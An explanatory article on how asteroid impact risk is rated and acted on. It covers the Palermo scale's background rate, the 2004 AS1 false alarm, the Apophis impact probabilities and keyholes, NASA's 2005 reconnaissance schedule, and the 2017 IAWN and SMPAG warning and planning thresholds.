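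The same asteroid goes from 30% below the background to 3.5 times above it. Farnocchia's figure of one such impact every 5,000 years would put the asteroid at +1.3, higher than the official peak for Apophis. Brown warned that his figures might be a lower limit on the risk, but small impacts are also much rarer in the NEOMOD 3 model than in the Palermo formula. The table uses the same diameters and energies as before.

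| Diameter and energy | Interval from the Palermo formula | Interval from NEOMOD 3 | Change in rating with NEOMOD 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m, 1.7 megatons | 51 years | 860 to 1,200 years | +1.2 to +1.4 |
| 100 m, 60 megatons | 880 years | 12,000 to 15,000 years | +1.1 to +1.2 |
| 300 m, 1,700 megatons | 13,000 years | 55,000 to 69,000 years | +0.6 to +0.7 |
| 1 km, 60,000 megatons | 220,000 years | 570,000 to 660,000 years | +0.4 to +0.5 |

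One reason for the gap is that a single power law fits the asteroid population poorly. *NEOWISE Observations of Near-Earth Objects* (2011) cites estimates that asteroids tens to hundreds of meters wide may be up to three times rarer than a power law implies. Keeping the 2002 formula makes new ratings comparable with old ones, but it greatly understates how unusual a threatening 50-meter asteroid is. A new curve would also change the order of the list, since it would raise the ratings of small asteroids more than those of large ones.

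### 2002 NT7, the first asteroid above zero

The LINEAR telescope in New Mexico found 2002 NT7, an asteroid up to 2 kilometers wide, on 9 July 2002. On 22 July NEODyS posted a rating of 0.18 for a possible impact on 1 February 2019, according to *(89959) 2002 NT7*. The rating fell to −0.25 three days later, and observations through 28 July ruled out the impact.

Sky & Telescope's *No Asteroid Strike in 2019* (2002) reports impact odds of 1 in 250,000 from JPL and about 1 in 90,000 from the Italian team. If the impact energy was a million megatons, the background chance over the sixteen and a half years before the possible impact was about 1 in 127,000. The Italian odds then give a rating of +0.15, above the background level, and JPL's give −0.29, below it.

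The BBC reported that the asteroid 2002 NT7 was on a collision course with Earth. In SpaceRef's *NEO News (07/25/02) Confusion on 2002 NT7* (2002), Morrison complained that press references to the Palermo Scale had made the confusion worse. The asteroid rated at most 1 on the Torino Scale. "The first asteroid ever to rate above zero" on the Palermo Scale sounds alarming, and readers would have to know how rare such large impacts are to see that this rating was compatible with odds of 1 in 90,000.

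### The background rate as a yardstick

It makes sense to compare an asteroid's risk with the background rate because people already live with that rate. If a newly found asteroid adds 1% to the danger from impacts over the next 30 years, nobody is noticeably less safe, and observers with limited telescope time can turn to something else. The comparison also prevents the common mistake of treating a 1 in 100,000 chance as negligible whatever the asteroid's size.

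Chesley and colleagues counted all asteroids in the background, including those known to be harmless, so that a rating would keep the same meaning from year to year. A background of only undiscovered asteroids would shrink as surveys progress, but it would be closer to the danger people actually face. Suppose surveys have found 95% of asteroids wider than a kilometer and ruled out any impact by them this century. The undiscovered ones then pose 5% of the background risk. A newly found asteroid with a rating of −1, which means 10% of the background risk, would be twice as likely to hit as all the undiscovered ones together.

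A rating of 0 also does not show whether the background risk is acceptable. Governments pay for asteroid surveys because they think that risk is worth reducing. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) compares the frequency of impacts with that of other preventable causes of death, which bears more directly on whether the risk is acceptable.

The background rate is much less useful for deciding whether to act. Acting against a possible impact is worthwhile, on average, if

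p × L × s > C

where L is the loss the impact would cause, s is the share of that loss the action would prevent, and C is the cost of acting. The background rate does not appear. Take an asteroid like the one over Chelyabinsk, with half a megaton of energy, and suppose it is certain to hit in 20 years. The Palermo formula implies such an impact about every 19 years, so the asteroid rates −0.02, just below background. Telling people to stay away from windows on the day would still be well worth the trouble.

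Chesley and colleagues made a similar judgment about 1994 WR12, an asteroid about 130 meters wide. Its possible impacts in the 2070s had a combined probability of about 1 in 3,700 and a combined rating of −2.44, in the band for no likely consequences. They still singled it out as the only noteworthy hazard that nobody could yet rule out, because astronomers had lost track of it. Looking for it again would cost very little compared with the damage from a 70-megaton explosion.

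People can also act on a known asteroid. A spacecraft could reach it, and a city could be evacuated before the impact date. The background risk, by contrast, is an average over mostly undiscovered asteroids, and the main way to reduce it is to search for them and identify the threats. An agency deciding how to spend its next million dollars should compare what the money would achieve in each case. The money may well do more good against one asteroid that poses half the background risk than against the entire background.

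Knowing the orbit also narrows down where the asteroid could hit. *Population Vulnerability Models for Asteroid Impact Risk Assessment* (2017) notes that both scales omit location, although an impact near a large city would do far more damage than the same impact in a desert. Two asteroids with the same Palermo rating can therefore justify very different precautions.

The formula's treatment of time also suits observers better than engineers. A 1% chance of an 8-megaton impact rates −0.66 if the date is eight years away and −1.66 if it is 80 years away. The lower rating makes sense for someone deciding what to observe tonight, since there will be many more chances to observe the later threat. But the extra time also makes deflection easier, so the threat that engineers could do more about gets the lower rating.

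## Apophis in 2004: a 2.7% chance of impact

In December 2004 astronomers calculated a 2.7% chance that Apophis, an asteroid a few hundred meters wide, would hit Earth in April 2029. They had no agreed rule for notifying governments, although a false alarm in January 2004 had shown that they needed one.

### The one-night scare over 2004 AS1

On the evening of 13 January 2004, Tim Spahr of the Minor Planet Center processed four images of a moving object, taken over one hour by LINEAR, a telescope survey in New Mexico. He posted a predicted path on a public web page to help other observers find it. Less than an hour later, Reiner Stoss, an amateur astronomer, noticed that on that path the object would become 40 times brighter within a day, which meant it would be about six times closer. Alan Harris, an asteroid researcher, worked out that anything on that path would hit Earth the next day.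 The center had published an impact prediction without noticing, according to an account by Clark Chapman that Morrison (2004) reprints in *NEO News (02/19/04) Short warning times (and how to deal with them)*.

The center kept single-night data private, so analysts at JPL didn't get the four positions until an hour and three quarters after Harris raised the alarm. Meanwhile, Marsden replaced the posted path with one that led away from Earth, and an hour later Spahr replaced Marsden's path with one that narrowly missed Earth. Neither man had any new observations. JPL put the chance of impact at about 1 in 4. The object seemed to be 30 meters wide, large enough to do damage on the ground. Whitehouse (2004) reported in *Earth almost put on impact alert* that researchers considered calling President Bush, who was due to give a speech on space policy at NASA headquarters the next day. Marsden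 was amazed that four observations had caused so much heated discussion.

Brian Warner, an amateur astronomer in Colorado, settled the question that night by pointing a 20-inch telescope at the patch of sky where the object would be if it were going to hit Earth and finding nothing. The asteroid, later designated 2004 AS1, was larger and much farther away than it had first appeared, and it never came within millions of miles of Earth.

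A warning sent before Warner's search would have frightened people about an impact that one observer could rule out in an evening. The 1 in 4 estimate was also weak, because an hour of images hardly constrains an asteroid's distance, so the result must have depended heavily on which distances the analysts treated as likely. Harris said in Universe Today's *The Asteroid That Almost Hit* that he thought everyone involved realized a larger, more distant object was more likely.

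In February the International Astronomical Union's working group on near-Earth objects, which Morrison chaired, admitted that its review procedure did not cover impacts within days. It called for international planning on how to notify governments and the public. In the meantime, it asked astronomers to share raw data at once and to search first along the path that would lead to an impact, as Warner had done.

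### Eight days in December

Roy Tucker, David Tholen and Fabrizio Bernardi discovered Apophis, then called 2004 MN4, from Kitt Peak in Arizona on 19 June 2004. They observed it on two nights and then lost it in bad weather. A clock error and a faulty calibration made some of their measured positions wrong by almost 2 arcseconds. Gordon Garradd found the asteroid again from Siding Spring in Australia on 18 December.

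Chesley, who ran Sentry at JPL, later published the daily probabilities. The table also includes figures from notices and press reports of the time.

| Date | Chance of impact in April 2029 | Torino level | Who knew the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 December | 0.02% | 1 | The JPL and Pisa teams |
| 23 December | 0.4% (JPL), 0.6% (Pisa) | 2 | Anyone reading their web pages |
| 24 December | 1.6% | 4 | The same, and the press |
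| 25 December | 2.2% | 4 | The same |
| 27 December, at the peak | 2.7% | 4 | The same |
| 27 December, after the precovery | effectively zero | 0 | The same |

On 20 December the June positions fitted so badly that the JPL and Pisa teams both held the result back. Chesley asked Tholen to remeasure the June images and asked other observers for new ones. Two days later, with only one of the June nights corrected, the Pisa software gave level 2, and the teams again decided to wait. Tholen finished the second night on 23 December. The result was still level 2, and the teams published it simultaneously. In its notice, reproduced in Astromart's *Near-Earth Asteroid 2004 MN4 Reaches Highest Score To Date On Hazard Scale*, JPL gave odds of around 1 in 300 and advised that they "should not be of public concern".

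On Christmas Eve, ten more observations moved the asteroid to level 4 on the Torino scale. In its update that day, JPL stressed that new data had a better than 98% chance of ruling out the impact. JPL was already using the milder Torino wording that became public the following April, while Britt, reporting for Space.com, used the old description of level 4, "events meriting concern". Morrison (2005), in *NEO News (01/27/05) MN4 & Deep Impact*, recalls that few people other than specialists were interested at first, and that science journalists turned to the Indian Ocean tsunami on 26 December.

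The probability peaked the next day. Astronomy's *2004 MN4* gave the odds as 1 in 37, based on 169 observations. *2004 MN4 keyholes* (Valsecchi, Milani and colleagues, 2005) gave Pisa's figure as slightly lower, at 2.6%. Then Jeff Larsen and Anne Descour of Spacewatch, a survey near Tucson, found very faint images of the asteroid in pictures taken on 15 March 2004. These added three months to the observed orbit, enough to exclude an impact in 2029. *Possibility of an Earth Impact in 2029 Ruled Out* (Yeomans, Chesley and Chodas, 2004) announced the result the same day.

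Some official summaries, including *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat*, give the December rating as 2. That document was written for the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), in which space agencies plan missions against threatening asteroids. The rating was 2 only on 23 December and later rose to 4. *Near-Earth Asteroid 2004 MN4*, a statement Binzel (2004) wrote for the International Astronomical Union three days after the all-clear, records both ratings.

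Morrison called the climb unusual because new data more often lower the odds. Small rises are normal, but this one was unusually long. By the rule that limits how often a probability can climb, at most 15% of asteroids with a 0.4% chance of impact ever reach 2.7%. Marsden complained to Adler about "the silly business last December", when the Torino numbers jumped from day to day. He claimed that his ratio would have avoided this, but it would have jumped too, from 0.0002 with 1.7 days of data to 0.02 (187 days divided by 24.3 years) once astronomers added the June observations. That is twice his cut-off of 0.01.

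No rule required anyone to tell a government about the possible impact, which was too far in the future to merit officials' attention under the wording of the Torino scale. The International Astronomical Union's review was voluntary, and agreement between Sentry and the Pisa system was enough to satisfy it. Nobody had set a probability at which a warning must go out or mission planning must begin. SMPAG accepted its first thresholds in February 2017.

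The teams improvised well. With the possible impact 24 years away, holding the result for three days did almost no harm and gave Tholen time to correct the June data. The same delay would have been indefensible for 2004 AS1 if that asteroid had really been a day from impact.

### The error in the precovery images

The March images ended the alarm, but the positions measured from them were wrong. Based on those positions, Apophis would pass 10.1 Earth radii from Earth's center in 2029, give or take 2.6. Radar observations from Arecibo, Puerto Rico, in late January 2005 showed that it would pass at 5.6 Earth radii, 28,000 kilometers closer. *Predicting the Earth encounters of (99942) Apophis* (Giorgini, Benner and colleagues, 2008) traced the difference to an error of 1.4 arcseconds in the March positions. According to the orbit calculated before the radar observations, the odds against so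 large a correction were about two million to one.

The all-clear was still right, since the radar data would have excluded an impact in 2029 however the analysts weighted the March images. But another correction of the same size in the same direction would have put the predicted path at 1.2 Earth radii from Earth's center, just above the surface. The poor fit had made the June errors obvious, but analysts could not detect the March errors until the radar data arrived. Precovery images therefore still need checking, even when they convincingly end an alarm.

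In *Radar Observations Refine the Future Motion of Asteroid 2004 MN4*, Chodas, Chesley and colleagues (2005) announced that the asteroid would pass just below the altitude of geosynchronous satellites in 2029. An asteroid of this size comes that close only about once in 1,300 years. They said no later encounter this century was of concern, but the closer flyby had made the asteroid's path afterwards much harder to predict.

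### The 2036 keyhole

Earth's gravity will change Apophis's orbit during the 2029 flyby, and the size of the change depends on exactly where the asteroid passes. If its new orbital period is 426 days, six orbits take seven years, and it meets Earth again on 13 April 2036. To hit Earth on that date, it would have to pass through a keyhole, a small region near Earth from which the new orbit leads to an impact. Chesley calculated that the 2036 keyhole was 610 meters wide. Other keyholes led to possible impacts in years such as 2034, 2035 and 2037, and neighboring keyholes were at least 1,000 kilometers apart.

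The chance of passing through a keyhole much narrower than the uncertainty in the asteroid's position is roughly

P = w / (σ√(2π)) × e^(−z²/2)

where w is the keyhole's width, σ is the standard deviation of the predicted position in 2029, and z is the number of standard deviations between the keyhole and the most likely position. Early in 2006, σ was 753 kilometers and z was 1.2, which gives about 1 in 6,400. After radar observations in May, σ was 588 kilometers and z was 2.1, which gives 1 in 22,000. Giorgini and colleagues calculated 1 in 6,200 and 1 in 24,000 from the full set of possible orbits.

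The formula also gives the highest possible impact probability for each value of σ. Even if the most likely position is in the middle of the keyhole (z = 0), the probability cannot exceed 1% until σ falls to about 24 kilometers, or 20% until it falls to 1.2 kilometers. An asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2036 could therefore have had a fairly low estimated impact probability for most of the time left to deflect it.

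The narrow keyhole made deflection easier, however. A small push along the orbit shifts an asteroid's position by

ΔX = 3 × ΔV × ΔT

where ΔV is the change in speed and ΔT is the time since the push. A change of 0.1 millimeters a second shifts Apophis by about 28 kilometers in three years, some 46 times the keyhole's width. Chesley thought that a one-ton spacecraft hitting it at a few kilometers a second could do this. After the flyby, engineers would have to move the asteroid by at least Earth's diameter instead of roughly half a mile, as The Christian Science Monitor's *An asteroid, headed our way* explained. In practice the deadline for preventing an impact in 2036 was therefore April 2029.

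### Schweickart's case for a transponder

Rusty Schweickart, a former Apollo astronaut, chaired the B612 Foundation, a private group that wanted governments to prepare for asteroid impacts. He feared that astronomers would learn too late whether Apophis was heading for the keyhole. In *A Call to (Considered) Action* (Schweickart, 2005), he allowed 14 years to plan, build and carry out a deflection, which had to be finished by 2027 or 2028. The decision therefore had to come by 2014.

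He argued that by then optical telescopes could show at most a 1 in 100 chance of impact, even if the asteroid was going to hit. Radar might raise that to 1 in 50. A transponder, a radio placed on the asteroid that answers signals from Earth, would raise it to about 1 in 10. He doubted that any government would spend a billion dollars on a deflection for a 1 in 1,000 chance of impact, but thought 1 in 10 would be enough to start preparing one. On 6 June 2005 he wrote to NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, asking the agency to check this analysis and consider sending a transponder soon.

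Schweickart's argument about timing was sound if a deflection took 14 years. His argument about cost was weaker. He put the damage from a tsunami at $400 billion and the chance of impact at 1 in 10,000, which justifies spending only $40 million on a mission that would cost $300 million to $400 million. He justified the mission by expecting the probability to rise about tenfold by 2012, which would justify spending $400 million.

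But the probability had at most a one in ten chance of rising that far, so by Schweickart's figures the mission was still worth only $40 million as insurance. Its scientific results would have had to justify the rest of its cost. Schweickart argued that the mission could compete on scientific grounds, and he asked for experts to check his numbers.

### NASA's schedule

Mary Cleave, who headed NASA's science programs, replied on 12 October 2005 with an analysis by Chesley. David (2005), in *Asteroid Apophis*, quotes her conclusion that more expensive action could wait until after the observations of 2013, because 16 years would then remain. The following sequence comes from Chesley's paper and the timetable in Boyle (2005), *NASA sets schedule for handling asteroid threat*. Each step after 2013 depended on the threat remaining.

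| Date | Step | What astronomers would know |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Observe with radar and telescopes | 95% chance of ruling out the 2036 impact; otherwise a probability of at most about 1% |
| 2014 | Start a reconnaissance mission and study deflection designs | No major change |
| 2019 to 2020 | Track the asteroid by transponder for a year | Position in 2029 to about 100 meters, enough to confirm or exclude the impact |
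| About 2020 | Start building the deflection spacecraft | Results from the transponder |
| 2021 | Observe again with radar, then launch | Without a transponder: 99.8% chance of having ruled out the impact; otherwise a probability of at most about 20% |
| 2024 to 2028 | Hit the asteroid | Whether the deflection worked |
| April 2029 | Apophis passes Earth | Too late for a practical deflection |

NASA and Schweickart agreed that a transponder mission should come before any deflection mission, but they disagreed about how long the deflection would take. Schweickart estimated 14 years in his paper, and the B612 Foundation estimated 10 to 12 in its summary of the exchange. NASA estimated seven, because its Deep Impact mission had gone from initial planning to hitting a comet in less time than that. On NASA's estimate, there was time for both missions after 2013.

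The case for waiting holds up well on these figures. When NASA replied, the chance of a 2036 impact was 1 in 5,560. There was a 5% chance that an impact would still not have been ruled out after 2013. Any real impact would be among those cases, so the average probability in them would be 20 times higher, or about 1 in 280. At those odds, the expected loss on Schweickart's estimate is $1.4 billion, which easily justifies a $300 million reconnaissance mission. By waiting, NASA had a 95% chance of never having to pay for the mission. Without a transponder, there was a 0.2% chance that an impact would still not have been ruled out after 2021, and the average probability in those cases would be about 1 in 11.

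Harris supported NASA's decision and thought people had overlooked the 99.8% chance that ground observations alone would rule out an impact. He also accepted Schweickart's point that, even if Apophis were going to hit, these observations could never raise the calculated probability above one in five. The schedule called for sending a transponder in that case, so it depended on NASA acting in 2014 at an impact probability of 1% or less.

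NASA didn't say what probability of impact would justify the reconnaissance mission. Chesley wrote that the mission would follow if the threat was "deemed significant (a criterion that has yet to be defined)". Schweickart's figures were $300 million for the mission and $400 billion for the damage from an impact, so the mission would be worth its cost if the probability was above about 1 in 1,300, assuming that the impact would be prevented with the mission and not without it. Without an agreed threshold, officials could have spent 2014 arguing about whether 1 in 500 was enough, and the schedule had little room for that.

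The schedule also left little room for a failed deflection. If a spacecraft missed in 2024, only five years would remain before the possible impact in 2029, less time than NASA estimated it would need to build another. A backup would already have to be under construction, and Chesley listed backups among the issues a full design would have to settle.

The schedule also relied on the Arecibo radar at every opportunity through 2021. The B612 Foundation called the future of such radar "highly uncertain, even precarious". The Arecibo telescope collapsed in December 2020, three months before Chesley had expected it to get its best view of Apophis. By then astronomers no longer needed it to rule out an impact in 2036, but they might have needed it in the unlucky 5% of cases.

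Giorgini and colleagues raised a more technical problem, the slight push an asteroid gets from absorbing sunlight and radiating it away as heat. The direction of the push depends on the asteroid's spin, which nobody knew for Apophis in 2005. Chesley estimated that the effect could move its 2029 position by up to 500 kilometers, although less than 200 was much more likely. He expected to measure the spin around 2013 and included the remaining uncertainty in his forecasts. The standard calculation behind the published odds left the effect out. That mattered little when other errors amounted to thousands of kilometers, but by 2006 the standard deviation had fallen to 588 kilometers.

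Giorgini and colleagues found that forces from sunlight could shift Apophis by 82 to 4,720 Earth radii from the standard prediction by 2036. Errors in the assumed positions of the planets could add up to 23 Earth radii. An analyst using the standard model could therefore rule out an impact that was still possible. The impact probability they reported for 2036, 1 in 45,000, was correct only for the standard model, and they recommended giving a range of possible positions that accounted for the neglected forces.

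They also saw a way to deflect Apophis with sunlight. A change of even 0.5% in the amount it absorbed in 2018 could shift the asteroid by one Earth radius by 2036. But NASA's reconnaissance spacecraft would not have arrived until 2019, so keeping this option open would have meant starting earlier.

The B612 Foundation's strongest complaint was that no US agency was responsible for protecting Earth from impacts. It suggested that, for this reason, NASA might never have done the analysis without the foundation's letter. An agency with that responsibility would have routinely worked out the last safe decision date for every threatening asteroid.

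### The end of the threat and the 2029 flyby

*Apophis is less scary than it used to be* (Betts, October 2009) reported that the odds of an impact in 2036 had fallen to 1 in 250,000 after Tholen and collaborators measured images from 40 nights between 2004 and 2008. The improved orbit also revealed a roughly three-in-a-million chance of impact in 2068, according to JPL's *NASA Refines Asteroid Apophis Path Toward Earth*.

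On 10 January 2013, JPL's *NASA Rules Out Earth Impact in 2036 for Asteroid Apophis* (2013) put the odds of a 2036 impact below one in a million, effectively excluding it. The deciding data came from telescopes in New Mexico and Hawaii and from the Goldstone radar in California. NASA had reached the first date in its schedule and did not need a spacecraft. Chesley had given this outcome a 95% chance, so it is no evidence that the later steps would have worked.

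A radar campaign in March 2021 ruled out an impact in 2068. JPL announced on 25 March that Earth was safe from Apophis for more than 100 years. Green Bank Observatory's *Earth Is Safe From Asteroid Apophis for 100-Plus Years* attributes this finding to the new radar data combined with a precise orbit analysis.

On 13 April 2029 Apophis will pass about 38,000 kilometers from Earth's center, and people in parts of Europe, Africa and Asia will be able to see it without a telescope. ESA plans to launch its Ramses spacecraft in 2028 to reach the asteroid before the flyby and watch how Earth's gravity affects it. NASA plans to study it afterward with OSIRIS-APEX, the spacecraft that brought back samples of the asteroid Bennu in 2023.

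Sending a spacecraft to Apophis before the flyby carries a small risk, because an accidental collision could push the asteroid toward a keyhole. In *Precautionary Planetary Defence*, Boley and Byers (2021) want governments to consult SMPAG, which can only advise, before they launch or license such missions. They don't want severe limits on visits to Apophis, whose orbit makes passage through a keyhole improbable. In 2005, Harris had advised against a scientific mission that would strike the asteroid, "lest we have the misfortune to deflect it into a keyhole".

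## The agreed thresholds for warning and for planning

In 2017 astronomers and space agencies agreed on three criteria for warning and planning, which they had lacked during the Apophis alarm. They worked through two groups that grew out of United Nations recommendations. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issues warnings, and space agencies plan missions together in the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG). The United States and ESA have also written their own rules.

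### Who sits in IAWN and SMPAG

A United Nations working group called Action Team 14 recommended creating the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), according to Drolshagen, Kofler and Koschny's *Scope, objectives and first results of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2021). The General Assembly welcomed the recommendations in December 2013, ten months after the Chelyabinsk explosion, and both groups began work in 2014. One aim was to ensure that every country hears of a threat, including those with little ability to predict an impact themselves, as IAWN and SMPAG explain in *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2017).

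Neither group is part of the United Nations, and members join voluntarily. IAWN consists of observatories, space institutions, orbit specialists and amateur astronomers who have signed a statement of intent. It had eight signatories in early 2017, including a British amateur. IAWN's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2025) lists 61, from 28 countries. NASA chairs the network. When IAWN issues a warning, the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs passes it on to national delegations.

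SMPAG's members are space agencies and similar bodies that could contribute to a mission. In 2017 they included NASA, ESA and the agencies of Russia, Ukraine, Japan, Israel and Pakistan. The Global Challenges Foundation counted 20 members and six observers in October 2025. ESA chairs SMPAG but cannot order a mission. According to the current US strategy, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Preparedness Strategy for Near-Earth Object Hazards and Planetary Defense* (2023), the members would agree on a plan and each would recommend it to its own government.

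### The three criteria and the reasons for them

SMPAG and IAWN aimed to base the criteria on quantities astronomers can observe or calculate, so that crossing a threshold would trigger specific actions. SMPAG accepted the criteria on 1 February 2017 and revisited them that October.

| Action | Impact probability | Width | Time to impact | Absolute magnitude, if width is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
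| IAWN sends a warning | over 1% | over 10 m | any | about 28 |
| Preparedness planning begins on the ground | over 10% | over 20 m | within 20 years | about 27 |
| SMPAG begins planning missions | over 1% | over 50 m | within 50 years | about 26 |

SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* explains most of these numbers. The minimum size for a warning is 10 meters because the blast or fragments from most objects above that size could reach the ground. The 1% threshold is "a compromise between not being overly alarmist and not warning too late", and SMPAG adds that individuals and governments can understand such a figure. It also argues that an alert shows that IAWN works, which is a poor reason to alarm anyone because a drill would show the same thing.

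Lowering the threshold from 1% to 0.1% would give more time but could produce ten times as many warnings, and 999 in 1,000 of them would be false alarms instead of 99 in 100. Raising it to 10% would mean only nine in ten warnings were false, but an asteroid on course to hit Earth might stay below the threshold for years.

SMPAG chose 20 meters as the size threshold for preparations on the ground because of the damage at Chelyabinsk, caused by an asteroid it estimates was about 18 meters wide. Planners also need to know the risk corridor, the narrow band across Earth's surface where the asteroid could hit. SMPAG chose the 10% threshold because it makes the corridor possible to determine, and it considered 20 years not too long a period for planning.

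The 50-year limit for missions leaves time to study the asteroid with a spacecraft before trying to deflect it. SMPAG expects that spacecraft to deliver a transponder, as Schweickart wanted for Apophis. SMPAG states that agencies would not launch a mission against a 10- to 20-meter object, but it doesn't explain why planning starts at 50 meters and not at 30. The February 2017 status report set the limit at 50 meters but used a 100-meter asteroid as its example, so the 50-meter limit may have been chosen late.

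Astronomers often know only an asteroid's absolute magnitude, a measure of its brightness at a standard distance on which higher numbers mean fainter objects. The usual conversion is

width in meters = 1,329,000 × 10^(−H/5) / √a

where H is the absolute magnitude and a is the share of sunlight the asteroid reflects. SMPAG's magnitudes match its widths if the asteroid reflects 11% of sunlight in the first criterion, 7% in the second and 3% in the third. The third figure describes a very dark asteroid, and SMPAG chose it deliberately to be cautious. An object of magnitude 26 that reflects 20% of sunlight would be only 19 meters wide, about the size of the Chelyabinsk asteroid, but at a slightly brighter magnitude it would still count as a 50-meter threat until someone measured its size.

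### Why missions have a lower threshold than ground preparations

Space agencies begin planning at a 1% chance of impact, while emergency planners on the ground can wait for 10%, mainly because space missions need more lead time. The National Science and Technology Council's *Report on Near-Earth Object Impact Threat Emergency Protocols* (2021) estimates that a reconnaissance spacecraft would take three to four years to build, even from a well-understood design, and another six months to two years to reach the asteroid. Deep Impact took 65 months from approval to launch. NASA planned 35 months for DART, the spacecraft that changed a small asteroid's orbit in 2022.

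If engineers waited for the reconnaissance results before starting on a deflection spacecraft, the two missions would take roughly 7 to 13 years. The asteroid would then need more time to drift off course. Evacuation takes far less time, and the council assumes that any asteroid found early enough to deflect also leaves ample time to move people.

SMPAG's other reason, the need to locate the impact zone, is weaker than it looks. If the asteroid's possible positions evenly fill a strip, a 10% impact probability means the strip is still ten Earth diameters long, so the corridor of possible impact sites crosses one whole side of the planet. Better data make the corridor thinner, but it becomes much shorter only when the strip is about one Earth diameter long, and by then the impact is either nearly certain or nearly ruled out. The council similarly says that analysts may identify the corridor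 quickly but need years to shorten it to one region.

SMPAG's sample warning, for a hypothetical asteroid with a 4% chance of impact, places the impact in the Pacific near southern California. Astronomers could rarely be that specific when the chance of impact is only 4%. Naming one place would worry the wrong people and reassure others who were in equal danger along the corridor of possible impact sites.

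A better argument is that waiting until 10% spares emergency planners from preparing for at least nine-tenths of the asteroids that reach 1%, since at most one in ten of those ever reaches 10%. The drawback is that planning starts later for the asteroids that will hit. Chesley and Spahr's hypothetical impactor, for example, had a 7% chance of impact when it disappeared from view for four years. If it was wider than 50 meters, SMPAG would have started work before it disappeared, but planning on the ground would have had to wait until it reappeared, 11 years before impact.

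### Three invented asteroids

The table applies the criteria to three asteroids whose widths astronomers have measured. Scaled from Chelyabinsk, they carry 4, 13 and 1,700 megatons.

| Asteroid | Warning | Ground preparations | Mission planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m wide, 15% chance of impact in 8 years | Yes | Yes | No, too small |
| 60 m wide, 2% chance in 30 years | Yes | No, too unlikely and too far off | Yes |
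| 300 m wide, 0.8% chance in 12 years | No | No | No, too unlikely |

The 40-meter asteroid fails the size test for mission planning only because astronomers know its width. If they knew only its brightness, they would count it as wider than 50 meters unless it reflected less than about 4% of the sunlight reaching it. Measuring its width could therefore stop mission planning for an object with a 15% chance of hitting Earth and eight times the energy of the Chelyabinsk asteroid.

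The 300-meter asteroid meets none of the criteria, although it is the worst of the three threats. Its average energy is about 14 megatons, compared with 0.6 for the 40-meter asteroid and 0.3 for the 60-meter one. It would rate +0.9 on the Palermo Scale, close to the record of +1.1 that Apophis set. Astronomers would certainly discuss it, and the monitoring centers would list its probability publicly. But IAWN would have no duty to warn anyone, and SMPAG would have no duty to begin planning, even though the possible impact would be only 12 years away.

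Apophis would have met the first and third criteria on 24 December 2004, when its chance of impact in 2029 reached 1.6%. The criteria are poorly suited to the later threat of an impact in 2036. Because the keyhole was narrow, the probability of that impact might still have been below 1% in 2014, when NASA's schedule called for starting a reconnaissance mission, so SMPAG might not have begun planning in time. A lower threshold for impacts that depend on a keyhole would solve this.

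### The American rules

NASA's duty to report threats dates to letters the White House sent to Congress in October 2010. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *White House Specifies Agency Responsibilities for NEO Threats*, NASA would notify the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), FEMA would warn state and local officials, and the State Department would tell other countries.

NASA's binding procedure for notifications is Policy Directive 8740.1, *Notification and Communications Regarding Potential Near-Earth Object Threats* (2017), which took effect five days before SMPAG accepted its criteria. NASA's Planetary Defense Officer decides whether a notification is warranted. The officer must consider the asteroid's size and either its likelihood of impact or its closest distance, but the directive sets no numerical threshold for any of them.

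NASA's administrator then informs the White House. The directive lists the recipients in order of priority:

1. the National Security Council
2. the White House science office
3. the National Military Command Center
4. US Strategic Command
5. the State Department
6. the Department of Homeland Security, if the impact would affect US territory
7. US Northern Command

NASA informs Congress once the White House has acknowledged the notification. By 2021, NASA was also notifying US Space Command and US Indo-Pacific Command. The interagency group behind the 2021 protocols clarified that NASA can tell other federal agencies without White House approval, particularly when an impact may be only hours away, which would matter in another case like 2004 AS1.

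An advantage of the directive setting no number is that the officer could report the 300-meter asteroid at 0.8%. But the officer could also decide that a 1.5% chance did not warrant a notification. In practice NASA follows IAWN's 1% threshold. Borzych writes that NASA sent the required federal notifications about 2024 YR4 because its impact probability had exceeded that threshold.

The 2021 protocols do contain numbers. They adopt SMPAG's third criterion and add benchmarks for two further decisions.

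| Decision | Impact probability | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Plan missions | over 1% within 50 years | Wider than 50 m |
| Consider a reconnaissance mission | over 1% within 50 years | Wider than 50 m, with enough time for the mission, probably more than three years |
| Consider deflecting or breaking up the asteroid | over 10% within 50 years | Feasible, much more likely to help than to harm, and less likely to succeed if delayed; an impact would probably kill about 100 or more people in the United States or cost it more than the mission |

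The benchmark for reconnaissance supplies the criterion that NASA's 2005 schedule for Apophis lacked. The National Science and Technology Council argues, much as Schweickart did, that a reconnaissance mission would have scientific value even if the threat disappeared, so NASA could redirect money from similar missions. It estimates that a small spacecraft would cost about $70 million, plus up to $90 million for a dedicated launch.

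Given these costs, 1% seems too high a threshold for a large asteroid. Schweickart's figures imply that even a $300 million mission to Apophis could have been worth its cost at an impact probability of about 1 in 1,300, and a cheaper mission could be worth launching at a lower probability.

The 10% benchmark for deflection applies only to the United States, and it is for considering a mission, not for launching one. SMPAG has set no probability for launching a deflection mission. If an impact would cause this much damage only in other countries, the council recommends consulting them and sets no benchmark.

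The 2023 strategy lists the benchmarks among recent achievements. Its goal on emergency procedures calls for agencies to improve how they weigh the risks and benefits of missions and for a joint NASA-FEMA annex on notification, but sets no new probability threshold.

### ESA's rules and changes since 2017

Under its *Near-Earth Object Information Plan* (2016), which predates the 2017 criteria, ESA issues a warning when an object has at least a 1% chance of hitting Earth within 50 years and would probably release enough energy to affect people, infrastructure, land, water, satellites or transport. The rule sets no minimum width, so a 9-meter iron asteroid might qualify under it but not under IAWN's. A 100-meter asteroid with a 2% chance of hitting in 70 years would qualify only under IAWN's rule.

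Before publishing, ESA has an independent source, such as JPL, check the data. Governments and emergency agencies then receive everything available, including the predicted impact zone and the likely damage. Under the plan, the media and the public may receive the orbit, probability, date, size and speed, but the impact zone is not listed. The zone would be hard to keep secret, since observers share their measurements openly and outside experts could calculate it themselves.

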